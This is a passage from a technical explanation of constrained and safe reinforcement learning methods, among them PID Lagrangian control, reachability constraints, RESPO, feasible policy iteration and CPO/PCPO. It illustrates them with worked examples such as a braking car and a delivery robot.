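The update in step 4 adds up all past deviations from the budget, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative) adds one term that depends on the present deviation and one that depends on how fast the deviation is changing. If e is J_c(π) − d, the multiplier becomes

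λ = max{0, K_I Σe + K_P e + K_D Δe},

where the three constants K set the strength of each term and K_I plays the part of η.

In the example, the proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as p exceeds 0.5, before the excess accumulates. It adds −2500αK_P(p − 0.5) to each change in p, which pulls p back towards 0.5. With small steps and no derivative term, the spiral turns inwards if K_P is larger than K_I. Yang et al. report that Stooke et al. (2020) and Peng et al. (2022) used PID control to dampen large swings in reward and cost during training.

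A PID controller cannot help an algorithm that jumps to the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, because in the example that policy's cost is always either 0 or 50. The controller also does not keep the early policies within the budget. Even the final mixture has a cost of 50 in half its runs, which would be unacceptable if that cost stood for a collision.

Yang and colleagues' review also describes a different remedy. In 2022, Liu and colleagues addressed the instability with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two simpler problems. The first is to choose a distribution over actions, which the network need not be able to represent. This freedom makes the constrained problem convex, so the algorithm can solve it analytically.

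### Why a zero budget leaves no slack

A state-wise constraint corresponds to a budget of zero, and the duality theorem does not apply in this case. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have J_c(π) < 0. Every safe policy therefore meets the budget exactly, and Slater's condition fails.

The amount to spare also limits how large the multiplier has to be. Suppose some policy π̃ costs φ less than the budget. If the gap is zero and λ* is the best multiplier, then

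P* = D(λ*) ≥ J(π̃) + λ*φ, so λ* ≤ (P* − J(π̃))/φ.

In the example above, the safe policy has φ = 25, so the limit is (1.5 − 1)/25 = 0.02, which equals the best multiplier. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a limit of the same form, 2/φ. The limit grows as φ shrinks, and there is no limit at φ = 0.

The multiplier may then have to be infinite. Suppose an agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a². With a budget of zero, the only permitted speed is 0. But for any λ of at least ½, the penalised return a − λa² is largest at a = 1/(2λ), which is never zero. The dual value D(λ) = 1/(4λ) approaches the optimal return of 0 as λ grows, but never reaches it. A zero budget does not always require an infinite multiplier. With the safe and risky policies above, any multiplier over 0.02 makes the safe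 policy the better one.

The update rule causes a further problem when d = 0. Step 4 becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_c(π), so the multiplier λ can never fall. Accidents early in training raise λ permanently, and a policy that still has occasional accidents while exploring keeps raising it until the penalty outweighs the reward.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a zero budget to PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Violations were low, but the reward stayed close to zero. They attributed this to the multiplier growing rapidly.

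### A multiplier for each state

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) changes both the safety function and the multiplier. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) requires the candidate's reachability function to satisfy F^π(x₀) ≤ 0 in every starting state inside X*, and the algorithm maximises the return from these states. From starting states outside X*, where a violation is inevitable, the algorithm minimises F^π(x₀) to make the worst violation as small as possible.

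With a separate constraint for each state, the method needs a separate multiplier for each state, so a neural network computes λ(x). The algorithm does not know X* in advance and therefore applies one formula to all starting states:

L(π, λ) = E[V^π(x₀) − λ(x₀)F^π(x₀)].

The multiplier can settle at a finite value inside X*, but outside it F^π(x₀) is positive for every policy and the multiplier grows without bound. Yu and colleagues therefore cap it at a large value. The growth is useful because it makes the safety term dominate the formula in exactly those states where the agent should ignore reward. They state that the solution to the capped problem matches that of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity.

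The reachability function also restores some of the slack that a zero budget removes. A car that brakes fully from 10 m/s, 12 metres from the obstacle, has a value of −7. This is below the limit of zero, so the multiplier for that state can fall again after bad driving has raised it. The slack disappears only at the edge of X*, where even full braking stops the car right at the obstacle.

If the starting states cover X*, every policy that satisfies the constraints has X* as its feasible region. But if training always starts the car 30 metres from the obstacle, a policy can satisfy every constraint and still crash from 6 metres, because training never required it to be safe from there.

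Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, using multi-time-scale stochastic approximation, in which parts of the algorithm learn at different speeds. They consider deterministic dynamics and policies. In experiments on low-dimensional problems and two suites of simulated tasks, safe-control-gym and Safety Gym, they report that their algorithm had better final performance and constraint satisfaction than the methods they compared it with.

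### Estimating where safety is possible

Ganai and colleagues object that RCRL does not apply to random dynamics and that it may leave an agent outside X* even when the agent could return. They also consider the reachability function a weak training signal. If a path contains violations of sizes 3, 2 and 2, its value is 3, the largest of them, and stays at 3 even if the agent learns to avoid the two smaller ones, whereas the discounted cost would fall.

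Their own method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), therefore uses the expected discounted cost from a state, V_c^π(x), together with an estimate of whether the state can be made safe. Let φ*(x) be the probability that the safest policy, the one with the lowest expected cost, will ever violate the constraint from x. A network p(x) learns to approximate it from the recursive equation

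p(x) = max{c(x), γp(x′)}.

The algorithm then maximises the average over starting states of

(1 − p)(V^π − λV_c^π) − pV_c^π.

Where p is close to 1, the reward drops out and the agent minimises only its cost, while a p close to 0 gives the ordinary Lagrangian with a zero budget. The same factor of 1 − p multiplies each update of λ, so accidents that no policy could avoid hardly raise λ. For deterministic tasks, Ganai and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to a feasible region whenever some policy can do so in finitely many steps.

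They also prove that RESPO almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a finite horizon, bounded rewards and costs, and smooth networks. The critics must learn fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the multiplier. Each learning rate must also shrink to zero relative to the one before it, so that each part learns as if the slower ones were constant.

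One assumption carries the name "strict feasibility", but it only requires a policy with V_c^π ≤ 0 wherever safety is possible. Since costs are non-negative, this means a cost of exactly zero. The assumption therefore does not supply the slack in Slater's condition, and the proof relies on a cap on the multiplier instead. To make sure that reducing cost always takes priority over reward, Ganai and colleagues derive that the cap should exceed

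R_max / ((1 − γ) γᵀ H_Δ P_min).

Here R_max is the largest reward, T the length of a run, H_Δ the smallest difference between two costs, and P_min the smallest probability of reaching a state in the sampled runs. Even with R_max, H_Δ and P_min all equal to 1, γ at 0.99 and runs of 1,000 steps, the cap must be over two million. A penalty weight that high would outweigh the reward in most training runs, so the formula is little help in choosing a practical cap.

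The experiments order the learning rates as the theorem does, but the ratios between them don't grow as they do in the theorem. The rates start at 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for p and 0.00005 for the multiplier. Each is about two to three times the next, and these ratios stay constant as all the rates fall linearly to zero.

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe methods and with unconstrained PPO on six simulated tasks, including driving a car to a goal and flying a drone in a circle. They trained each method with five random seeds and 9 million interactions per run. RESPO had no violations on HalfCheetah, a running task, and almost none on the drone task and on BallRun, in which a ball must stay below a speed limit. It usually earned the most reward among the safe methods. On PointButton, where the agent must press buttons while avoiding moving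 objects, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian earned the most on the drone task, but its safety cost was near its positive budget and well above RESPO's.

RCRL performed much less consistently here than in its designers' own tests, and tended to combine either high reward with high cost or low reward with low cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RCRL, which was not designed for the random dynamics or random policies in these tasks. The safety function h is also never negative in this study, so RCRL loses the slack it has when h measures a distance. On the car and button tasks, a version of Feasible Actor-Critic with a separate multiplier for each state and a zero budget on discounted cost earned very low reward, and its average multiplier grew to as much as nine times that of RESPO.

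Another experiment varied only the learning rate of p. Raising or lowering it tenfold roughly halved the reward, and a hundredfold change reduced the reward almost to zero, while violations generally stayed the same or fell. When p learned too slowly, the multiplier grew very large before p could identify the hopeless states. When p learned too fast, it tracked the candidate policy's risk of a violation instead of the safest policy's. States that a better policy could have made safe then counted as hopeless, and the algorithm stopped seeking reward in them.

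## Constraints computed from the previous policy

An algorithm can evaluate the previous policy, π_k, once at the start of the update and require the candidate to stay where π_k could still keep the agent safe, rather than estimate long-run safety again for every candidate. The update then has a solution in every state from which π_k is safe, but the constraint rules out some safe behaviour. The algorithm can recover this behaviour over several updates only if it keeps replacing the reference policy and has a separate rule for the states where π_k is unsafe.

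### A limit on the next state

With F^k as shorthand for F^{π_k}, the constraint is

F^k(x₀) ≤ 0 and F^k(x₁) ≤ 0,

where the states with F^k(x) ≤ 0 form X^k, the feasible region of π_k. The agent must be in X^k now and still be there after the candidate's first action.

Since only that one action matters, the algorithm does not have to predict where the candidate policy would take the agent many steps later. In each state, it looks up F^k at the possible next states, discards the actions that lead out of X^k, and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

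The maximum feasible region X* is not known in advance, so the algorithm uses X^k in its place. This substitution works for state-wise constraints. When the cost budget is positive, Lyapunov methods use the previous policy's costs to build a different function.

### Why the previous policy always qualifies

If x₀ lies in X^k, the path that π_k follows from x₀ never violates the real-time constraint. The part of this path from x₁ onward is the path that π_k follows from x₁, so it contains no violation either. Hence π_k itself satisfies the constraint F^k(x₁) ≤ 0. At every state in X^k, the update therefore has at least one feasible solution, π_k, although it may find nothing better.

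If a candidate policy satisfies the constraint in every state of X^k, its first action leads from x₀ to a state x₁ in X^k. The constraint also holds at x₁, so x₂ is in X^k, and so on by induction. X^k is therefore forward invariant under the candidate. Since h(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in X^k, the candidate never violates the real-time constraint from any state in X^k. The candidate does not have to act like the previous policy π_k, which is used only to show that at least one safe continuation always exists.

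The same argument holds if the agent switches between different constraint-satisfying policies along the way, so every state in X^k is endlessly feasible. Outside X^k, the first inequality fails and no state is even initially feasible. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that

X_init = X_edls = X^k ⊆ X*.

X^k equals X* only if π_k avoids every accident that some other policy could have avoided, which is rarely true early in training.

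### How much safe driving the constraint excludes

Suppose that the previous policy always brakes at 5 m/s². In continuous time, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, and the reachability function is

F^k(x) = −d + v²/10.

X^k contains the states with d ≥ v²/10. At 10 m/s, this means a distance of at least 10 metres.

At 12 metres and 10 m/s, F^k equals −2, so the car may coast for 2 metres. At that point F^k is zero. If the car brakes at rate b, F^k changes at a rate of

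v(1 − b/5),

which is positive for any b below 5. The car must therefore brake at 5 m/s² or more to stay in X^k. A constraint based on the maximum feasible region would let it coast for 7 metres and then brake fully over the last 5. The previous policy's constraint thus rules out 5 of the 7 metres of safe coasting.

Whether this reduces the reward depends on the task. The braking task penalises the square of the deceleration, so coasting for 7 metres and then braking fully is a poor choice anyway. Constant braking at about 4.2 m/s² also stops the car just before the obstacle, but with a much smaller penalty, and keeps it inside X^k throughout. If the task instead rewarded covering the distance quickly, braking late would earn more, and the constraint would lower the best attainable reward.

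The loss is more serious at 7 metres and 10 m/s. Full braking would stop the car with 2 metres to spare, but F^k equals 3 and no candidate can satisfy the constraint.

If an algorithm kept the same reference policy in every update, both losses would be permanent. The car would always have to start braking at v²/10 metres, and the constraint would never have a solution at 7 metres. At best, the algorithm would learn the best policy among those that never leave the original X^k.

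A frozen reference policy does not cause this harm if it is already as safe as possible. For example, Yang and colleagues built their reachability constraint for the braking car from constant full braking. This is obviously the safest policy for a car that can only brake or coast, but in most tasks the algorithm has to find the safest policy.

Even an ideal reference does not make a half-trained candidate safe. When Yang and colleagues trained a neural network under this constraint, the early policies satisfied it in a much larger set of states than the set from which they kept satisfying it. The constraint only requires the next state to be in the region, and a fast car can meet that requirement at one step but fail to meet it a few steps later. Under the barrier constraint, which also limits how quickly the car may approach the boundary, the two sets nearly coincided throughout training.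 The guarantee of invariance applies only to a candidate that satisfies the constraint in every state of the region.

### A separate rule outside the region

Where F^k(x₀) > 0, the algorithm needs another way to choose an action. If it kept the action of π_k, the feasible region would never grow. Every state on the way from x₀ to π_k's first violation is also outside X^k, because π_k reaches the same violation from there. A new policy that copies π_k in all these states therefore follows the same path to that violation.

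Yang and colleagues instead choose the action that makes F^k(x₁) as small as possible and ignore the reward. For the car, F^k changes at a rate of v(1 − b/5), which is lowest when b is 10, so the rule selects full braking. Starting from 7 metres and 10 m/s, the value after t seconds is

F^k = 3 − 10t + 5t².

This reaches zero after about 0.37 seconds. The car is then moving at 6.3 m/s and is 4 metres from the obstacle, which is just enough room for the previous policy to stop. From this point on, the rule for states inside X^k applies and keeps the car in X^k. The new policy is therefore safe from 7 metres, where the previous policy would crash.

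The table gives the outcome for several distances at a starting speed of 10 m/s.

| Distance (m) | F^k | Previous policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | Stops 2 m short | Starts inside X^k |
| 9 | 1 | Crashes | Enters X^k after 0.11 s, at 8.9 m/s |
| 7 | 3 | Crashes | Enters X^k after 0.37 s, at 6.3 m/s |
| 5 | 5 | Crashes | Stops right at the obstacle after 1 s |
| 4 | 6 | Crashes | Crashes |

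A single update enlarges the feasible region from d ≥ v²/10 to the maximum, d ≥ v²/20. During full braking, d − v²/20 stays constant and equals the distance that will be left when the car stops. If this distance is positive, the car enters X^k before it comes to rest.

Such fast growth is specific to this example, where full braking lowers F^k most over the next instant and is also the safest action in the long run. In other tasks, the rule can select a poor action because F^k measures what happens if the previous policy takes over after one step.

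In one example, five rooms stand in a row next to a refuge where the agent can stay safely forever. In room i, the agent can either move one room closer to the refuge or enter a corridor that ends in an unavoidable accident 3i steps later. The previous policy always enters the corridor. With the constraint decay function γ^N and γ = 0.9, the agent in room 1 chooses the refuge, with a value of 0, over the corridor, with a value of 0.73. In room 2, it chooses the corridor, with a value of 0.53, over room 1, with a value of 0.66, because the corridor's accident is further away. The agent makes the same mistake in rooms 3 to 5.

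After this update, room 1 is safe and has a value of 0, so the next update sends the agent from room 2 to room 1. The agent in room 3 still enters its corridor, because the value of room 2 comes from a policy that enters the corridor there. The feasible region grows by one room per update and takes five updates to include every room.

### Feasible policy iteration

Yang and colleagues combine the rules for the inside and outside of X^k in an algorithm called feasible policy iteration, which they first published in April 2023 and last revised in March 2025. It adds a safety calculation to the two steps of ordinary policy iteration. Each round consists of three steps:

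1. Policy evaluation computes V^k, the value function of the previous policy, by solving V^k(x) = r(x, π_k(x)) + γV^k(x′).
2. Region identification computes F^k from its own recursive equation. The states with F^k(x) ≤ 0 form X^k.
3. Region-wise policy improvement chooses a new action in every state. Inside X^k, it maximises r(x, u) + γV^k(x′) over the actions u for which x′ is also in X^k. Outside X^k, it minimises F^k(x′).

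The resulting policy becomes π_{k+1} and serves as the reference in the next round.

In a model with finitely many states, the first two steps can be exact. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if π_k leads from state i to state j and 0 otherwise. Then V^k = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where r lists the rewards that π_k earns in each state. The constraint decay function has a similar solution,

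F^k = (I − γCP)⁻¹c,

where c marks the states that violate the constraint, and C is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − c. The matrix C stops the calculation at the first violation.

Policy improvement needs no multiplier or trust region. The algorithm can treat each state separately because V^k and F^k already summarise everything that happens after the next step.

In the braking car example, updating the reference allows two changes that the original reference would have ruled out. After the first update, the car is safe from 7 metres and 10 m/s, but it brakes fully until it enters the old region, although constant braking at about 7.1 m/s² would be enough. In the second round, this state lies inside the new policy's feasible region, so the algorithm can consider the reward there and choose gentler braking. The car at 12 metres can also now coast for 7 metres instead of 2.

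### Why neither safety nor reward gets worse

Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible region never shrinks from one round to the next and that the value function never decreases at any state in the old region. The proof uses the recursive equations. For a policy π with feasibility function F^π, let R_πF be the right-hand side of the equation for F^π, with F^π replaced by any function F.

If F ≤ G in every state, then R_πF ≤ R_πG in every state. Repeatedly applying R_π converges to F^π.

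The proof also assumes that F^k is exactly zero inside X^k. This is true of the cost value function and the constraint decay function, which are never negative. The reachability function can fall below zero, so its negative values have to be set to zero first. Otherwise the claim would be false. At 12 metres, for example, a car that coasts before braking has a smaller safety margin than one that brakes at 5 m/s² from the start, although both are safe.

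Outside X^k, the new policy minimises F^k at the next state, so it does at least as well as π_k. Inside X^k, both policies lead to a next state where F^k is zero. With R_k and R_{k+1} for the old and new policies, it follows that

R_{k+1}F^k ≤ R_kF^k = F^k.

Applying R_{k+1} to both sides again gives R_{k+1}R_{k+1}F^k ≤ R_{k+1}F^k ≤ F^k. Each further application can only lower the function or leave it unchanged, and the limit is F^{k+1}. Therefore

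F^{k+1} ≤ F^k in every state, and X^k ⊆ X^{k+1}.

The argument for the reward is almost the same. Let T_πV be r(x, π(x)) + γV(x′). Inside X^k, the action of π_k is one of the permitted actions, so the best permitted action gives T_{k+1}V^k ≥ T_kV^k = V^k. The new policy never leaves X^k once it starts there, so the inequality also holds at every later state on its path. Applying T_{k+1} repeatedly gives V^{k+1} ≥ V^k throughout X^k. Without the safety constraint, the path could enter states outside X^k, where the new policy was chosen without regard to the reward, and the argument would fail.

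Outside X^k, the reward can fall. At 7 metres and 10 m/s, the previous policy incurs a penalty of 25 per step until it crashes, whereas the new policy starts with a penalty of 100 per step. The algorithm allows this loss because it prioritizes safety wherever the previous policy is unsafe.

These results rule out the oscillation of the Lagrangian method. They also imply that if π₀ is safe from some set of states, all later policies are safe from those states too, so the agent can run any of them there during training. If π₀ is a random policy, however, there may be no such states.

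### How quickly the algorithm converges

Monotone improvement alone does not show that the algorithm reaches the best policy, since it could stall. For models with finitely many states and actions, Yang and colleagues also prove geometric convergence, in which a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor in every round. For the feasibility function,

max |F* − F^k| ≤ γᵏ max |F* − F⁰|,

where F* is the optimal feasibility function and both maxima are over all states.

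The proof compares each update with the optimal version of the recursive equation, R*, which uses the smallest value that any action can reach. One update lowers the feasibility function at least as much as one application of R*, so F^k is never greater than the result of applying R* to F⁰ k times. Each application of R* multiplies the distance to F* by at most γ, which gives the bound. When γ is 0.99, the bound falls to a hundredth of its initial value after 459 updates. The car needed only one update, so progress can be much faster than the bound.

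The bound on the value function has a narrower scope. Let V₀* be the highest value that any policy can achieve without leaving X⁰, the feasible region of the starting policy. Then

max (V₀* − V^k)₊ ≤ γᵏ max |V₀* − V⁰|,

where the maxima are only over the states in X⁰. The subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. They can occur because later policies may use a larger region than X⁰ and earn more than V₀*.

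If the starting policy causes an accident from every state, X⁰ is empty and the second bound applies to no states. The first bound still holds, since it does not depend on X⁰. Yang and colleagues also point out that any policy in the sequence can be treated as the starting policy, because the algorithm behaves the same way from there. Once some policy π_j has a large feasible region X^j, the second bound applies to that region. If X^j equals X*, the value function converges to the best value of any safe policy. Enlarging the region never lowers the best attainable value, because a policy that stays in the smaller region remains permitted.

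A state joins the feasible region only when its constraint decay value reaches exactly zero, so a small error in F^k does not by itself mean that the region is nearly complete. In the row of rooms, the value of room 5 under the starting policy is only 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, yet that policy causes an accident from there.

For the constraint decay function, the theorem nevertheless limits how many updates are needed to reach the maximum feasible region. In a model with n states, a path that revisits a state before any violation repeats the same loop forever and stays safe. Any first violation therefore occurs by step n − 1, so F^k(x) is either zero or at least γⁿ⁻¹. The initial error is at most 1, and after n updates it is at most γⁿ. Since this is less than γⁿ⁻¹, F^k must then be zero throughout X*, and the feasible region is the maximum one.

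From that point on, the bound on the value function applies to the whole of X*. Before then, the algorithm already improves the policy's reward inside each smaller region. Yang and colleagues regard this as the main point of the theorem. A simpler argument, that a finite model has finitely many policies, also shows that the algorithm must finish, but it applies to the reward only after the region has stopped growing.

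### What the convergence proof requires

Exact evaluation is practical only for small models. The car has two state variables, and a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 states. Yang and colleagues also study a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. At the same resolution, its grid would have 10¹² states, so they replace the tables with neural networks. The proof no longer applies exactly, because an error in F^k can let the agent leave the region it is supposed to stay in.

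The model must also be deterministic. With random dynamics, one action can lead to several next states, and all of them would have to lie in X^k for the agent to stay there with certainty. If a gust of wind could push a drone out of X^k from every state, no action would meet this requirement, however unlikely the gust.

Convergence also depends on the choice of feasibility function. The proof of geometric convergence requires every application of R_π to shrink errors. The undiscounted reachability function lacks this property, and the algorithm can get stuck when using it.

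For example, suppose a robot on a ledge can stand still or step off and fall 2 metres, and the previous policy steps off. If the robot stands still for one time step and then follows the previous policy, it still falls 2 metres, so both actions have a reachability value of 2. These values don't favour standing still, so the algorithm may select stepping off in every round.

With the constraint decay function, stepping off has a value of 1 because the next state already violates the constraint, while standing still has a value of γ. The algorithm therefore selects standing still, and the ledge becomes part of the feasible region. This problem does not arise for the car in the earlier example, even with the reachability function, because harder braking always reduces the depth of the predicted crash. Discounting the reachability function would also restore the convergence property, but it could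 misclassify unsafe states.

### A version for tasks with a goal

A feasible region can contain many states that are of little use to the agent. For example, a delivery robot can avoid collisions by staying parked in a quiet corner, but it then makes no deliveries. *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang, et al., 2024) therefore restricts the region to states from which the policy safely reaches a goal in a finite number of steps.

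Let N_g be the number of steps until the agent reaches the goal and N_c the number until it first violates the constraint. Their function is

F^π(x) = γ^N_g if the agent reaches the goal first,

F^π(x) = −γ^N_c if it violates the constraint first,

F^π(x) = 0 if it does neither.

This function reverses the sign convention used so far. A positive value means the policy reaches the goal safely, and a higher value means it arrives sooner. The function is the unique solution of a recursive equation, so the algorithm can find it by applying the equation repeatedly, as before.

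The update again treats the inside and outside of the previous policy's region separately. Inside, the algorithm maximises r(x, u) + γV^k(x′) subject to F^k(x′) > 0. Outside, it maximises F^k(x′) without a constraint. This second rule favours actions that avoid accidents, and it also pushes the policy to change its action in states from which the agent never reaches the goal. *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* presents the smaller region as a way to reduce safe but pointless exploration. In tests on a grid world, two control tasks and Safety Gym, Qin and colleagues report that their algorithm learned from fewer samples than the methods they compared it with, without being less safe.

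Qin and colleagues also state a theorem that the region never shrinks in a deterministic model. The constraint on the next state cannot guarantee this on its own. Suppose that rooms A and B both open onto the goal, and that the previous policy goes straight there from either room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each move between A and B and nothing for reaching the goal. Moving between the rooms in either direction satisfies the constraint, because the previous policy would reach the goal from either one. The updated policy therefore moves between them forever and never reaches the goal, so neither room is still in the region.

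An agent is safe as long as it stays in a set of safe states, but it can stay within reach of a goal forever without reaching it. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the rewards. For example, a positive reward for reaching the goal and zero reward elsewhere is enough. The previous policy then has a positive value throughout its region, and the new policy's value is at least as high there, so the new policy must also reach the goal.

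## Trust-region methods: estimating the new policy's cost from the old policy's data

A limit on the next state is enough for a state-wise constraint, but a positive cost budget requires an estimate of the candidate policy's total cost over a whole run before that policy has been run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) estimates this cost from runs of the previous policy. Its algorithm, CPO, is a mixed case because it constrains the candidate's cost but uses the previous policy's data. The estimate is reliable only for candidates close to the previous policy.

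### Keeping the previous policy's states

CPO starts from the identity that the candidate's cost exceeds J_c(π_k) by the average cost advantage, divided by 1 − γ. That average covers the states and actions that the candidate visits. Importance sampling can correct recorded data for the candidate's actions, with the weight π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) for each one. Correcting for the states is much harder, because the states an agent visits depend on all its earlier actions. CPO leaves the states as they are and uses

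Ĵ_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + E_k[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where E_k averages over the previous policy's states and the candidate's actions. This estimate is the surrogate cost.

An example with a delivery robot shows what the surrogate misses. In each run, the robot takes either the main route, which has no cost, or a shortcut through a busy corridor, where driving slowly has a cost of 1 and driving fast has a cost of 10. The example omits discounting because runs are so short. The previous policy takes the shortcut in 10% of runs and drives fast in 10% of those runs. Its average cost is therefore 1.9 per trip through the corridor and 0.19 per run. The table shows the effect of a candidate policy that raises both probabilities.

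| Probability of the shortcut, and of driving fast there | Surrogate cost | True cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.33 | 0.3525 | 0.0225 |
| 50% | 1.31 | 2.75 | 1.44 |

The surrogate uses the old average of 1.9 for the additional shortcuts, and it counts the faster driving only in the 10% of runs that used to enter the corridor. It therefore omits the additional fast driving in the additional shortcuts. This error is the product of two changes, so it is small for a small update. The change in the last row is eight times the change in the row above, and the error is 64 times as large. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a surrogate of this kind has the same value and gradient as the true quantity at π_k.

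CPO therefore adds a trust region. Each update maximises the reward version of the surrogate subject to

Ĵ_c(π) ≤ d and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

### How far the true cost can exceed the budget

A candidate can meet the budget according to the surrogate and still exceed it in reality. Achiam and colleagues derive a limit on the difference. In each state, let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. They prove that the shares of time the two policies spend in the various states differ in total by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the candidate's expected cost advantage. Each misplaced share of time then changes the average cost per step by at most ε, and dividing by 1 − γ converts this into the cost of a whole run. Since a KL limit of δ keeps the average of D below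 √(δ/2), the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140. If the budget is 25, the theorem guarantees only that the cost stays below about 165. When no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is higher than any policy's cost could be. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments. With the same ε, the last term is then about 563, although the highest possible cost is 200.

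ε falls as the candidate approaches the previous policy, so a fixed value of 0.1 may be too high for small steps. But ε is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only an average. A large change in a state that the previous policy rarely visited barely affects the average but can keep ε high.

There is also a stricter update, which adds the possible error to the constraint:

Ĵ_c(π) + β√KL ≤ d, with β = √2 γε / (1 − γ)².

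Every policy that satisfies this constraint meets the true budget. If the starting policy is within the budget, each later update also has a solution, since π_k has a KL divergence of zero from itself. However, the constraint allows only very small steps. In the example, β is about 1,400. If the previous policy is 5 below the budget, a candidate with the same surrogate cost may have a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, almost 800 times less than the 0.01 that CPO allows. Achiam and colleagues therefore replaced the additional term with a trust region. In their introduction, they claim guaranteed constraint satisfaction throughout training, but only the stricter update has that guarantee. The abstract's phrase, "near-constraint satisfaction", describes CPO better.

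### The linearised update

Even this version is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions of the change in parameters, Δ, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

maximise g_rᵀΔ

subject to e + g_cᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, e is the previous policy's excess over the budget, J_c(π_k) − d, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form

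Δ = H⁻¹(g_r − νg_c)/λ,

where ν is the price of cost and λ sets the length of the step. CPO computes both afresh in every update. By contrast, the multiplier in the Lagrangian method carries over from one round to the next, which is why it lags behind the policy and can oscillate.

Suppose that a policy has only two parameters, that H is the identity matrix, and that

g_r = (3, 4), g_c = (20, 0), δ = 0.01.

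The trust region is then a circle with a radius of 0.141, and only the first parameter affects the cost. If the previous policy's cost is 1 below the budget, the first parameter can rise by at most 0.05. CPO raises it by that amount and uses the remaining room in the circle to raise the second parameter by 0.132. The predicted reward rises by 0.68, and the predicted cost equals the budget.

The true cost can still be too high, because the gradients and the excess are estimated from a finite number of runs and the linear model is only approximate. CPO therefore uses a line search to shorten the step until the sampled estimates of the surrogate cost and KL divergence are within their limits. This check does not remove the error in the surrogate itself. The worst-case bound applies only to the exact update, not the linearised one.

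### When no update can meet the budget

A bad step or a random starting policy can leave π_k above the budget. The largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows is, to first order,

√(2δ g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c).

In the two-parameter example, this equals √(0.02 × 400), or about 2.8. The update has a solution if the previous policy exceeds the budget by 2, but if the excess is 5, no candidate inside the trust region meets the constraint.

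CPO then drops the reward from the problem and takes the largest step that reduces cost:

Δ = −√(2δ / g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c) H⁻¹g_c.

The predicted cost falls by 2.8 and the predicted reward by 0.42. The policy is still 2.2 above the budget, but if the gradients have not changed much, the next update has a solution again.

The infeasibility comes from the budget d, which the designer sets once for the whole of training. Replacing the reference policy π_k after each update does not prevent it, because π_k satisfies CPO's constraint only if its cost is at most d. Feasible policy iteration avoids the problem because its constraint changes with π_k. A fixed d keeps the task the same, but the reference policy has to change during training. Otherwise every candidate would stay within a trust region around one old policy, and training would soon stop making progress.

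### How CPO behaves in training

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot called Ant and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost close to its limit in every experiment and generally kept it there.

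They compared it with a Lagrangian method that took the same kind of trust-region steps but learned its multiplier gradually. The Lagrangian method usually met the cost limit by the end of training but not throughout. On Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. On the same task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

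In every task except Gather with the point mass, the algorithm made the constraint stricter by adding to the original cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The learning curves show this increased cost. In a separate comparison of the original cost, the addition made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, while CPO without it came close to the limit but was less reliable. The addition also helps when violations are rare. If no recorded run contains a violation, the original costs are all zero and don't show which policy changes would be dangerous, but the predicted probability can rise well before an accident.

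The method also takes a lot of work to implement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex. Later algorithms still use data from π_k but change how they search for the new policy.

### Improving the reward first and projecting afterwards

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update into two steps. PCPO first finds the highest-reward policy inside the trust region, ignoring cost. If that policy exceeds the cost budget, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. It can measure "nearest" by KL divergence or by the ordinary distance between parameters, which are the same in the two-parameter example.

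The table compares the predictions for one update of each algorithm.

| Previous policy's cost | Algorithm | Change in reward | Change in cost | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the budget | CPO | +0.68 | +1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1 below the budget | PCPO | +0.60 | +1.0 | 0.008 |
| 5 above the budget | CPO | −0.42 | −2.8 | 0.010 |
| 5 above the budget | PCPO | −0.30 | −5.0 | 0.038 |

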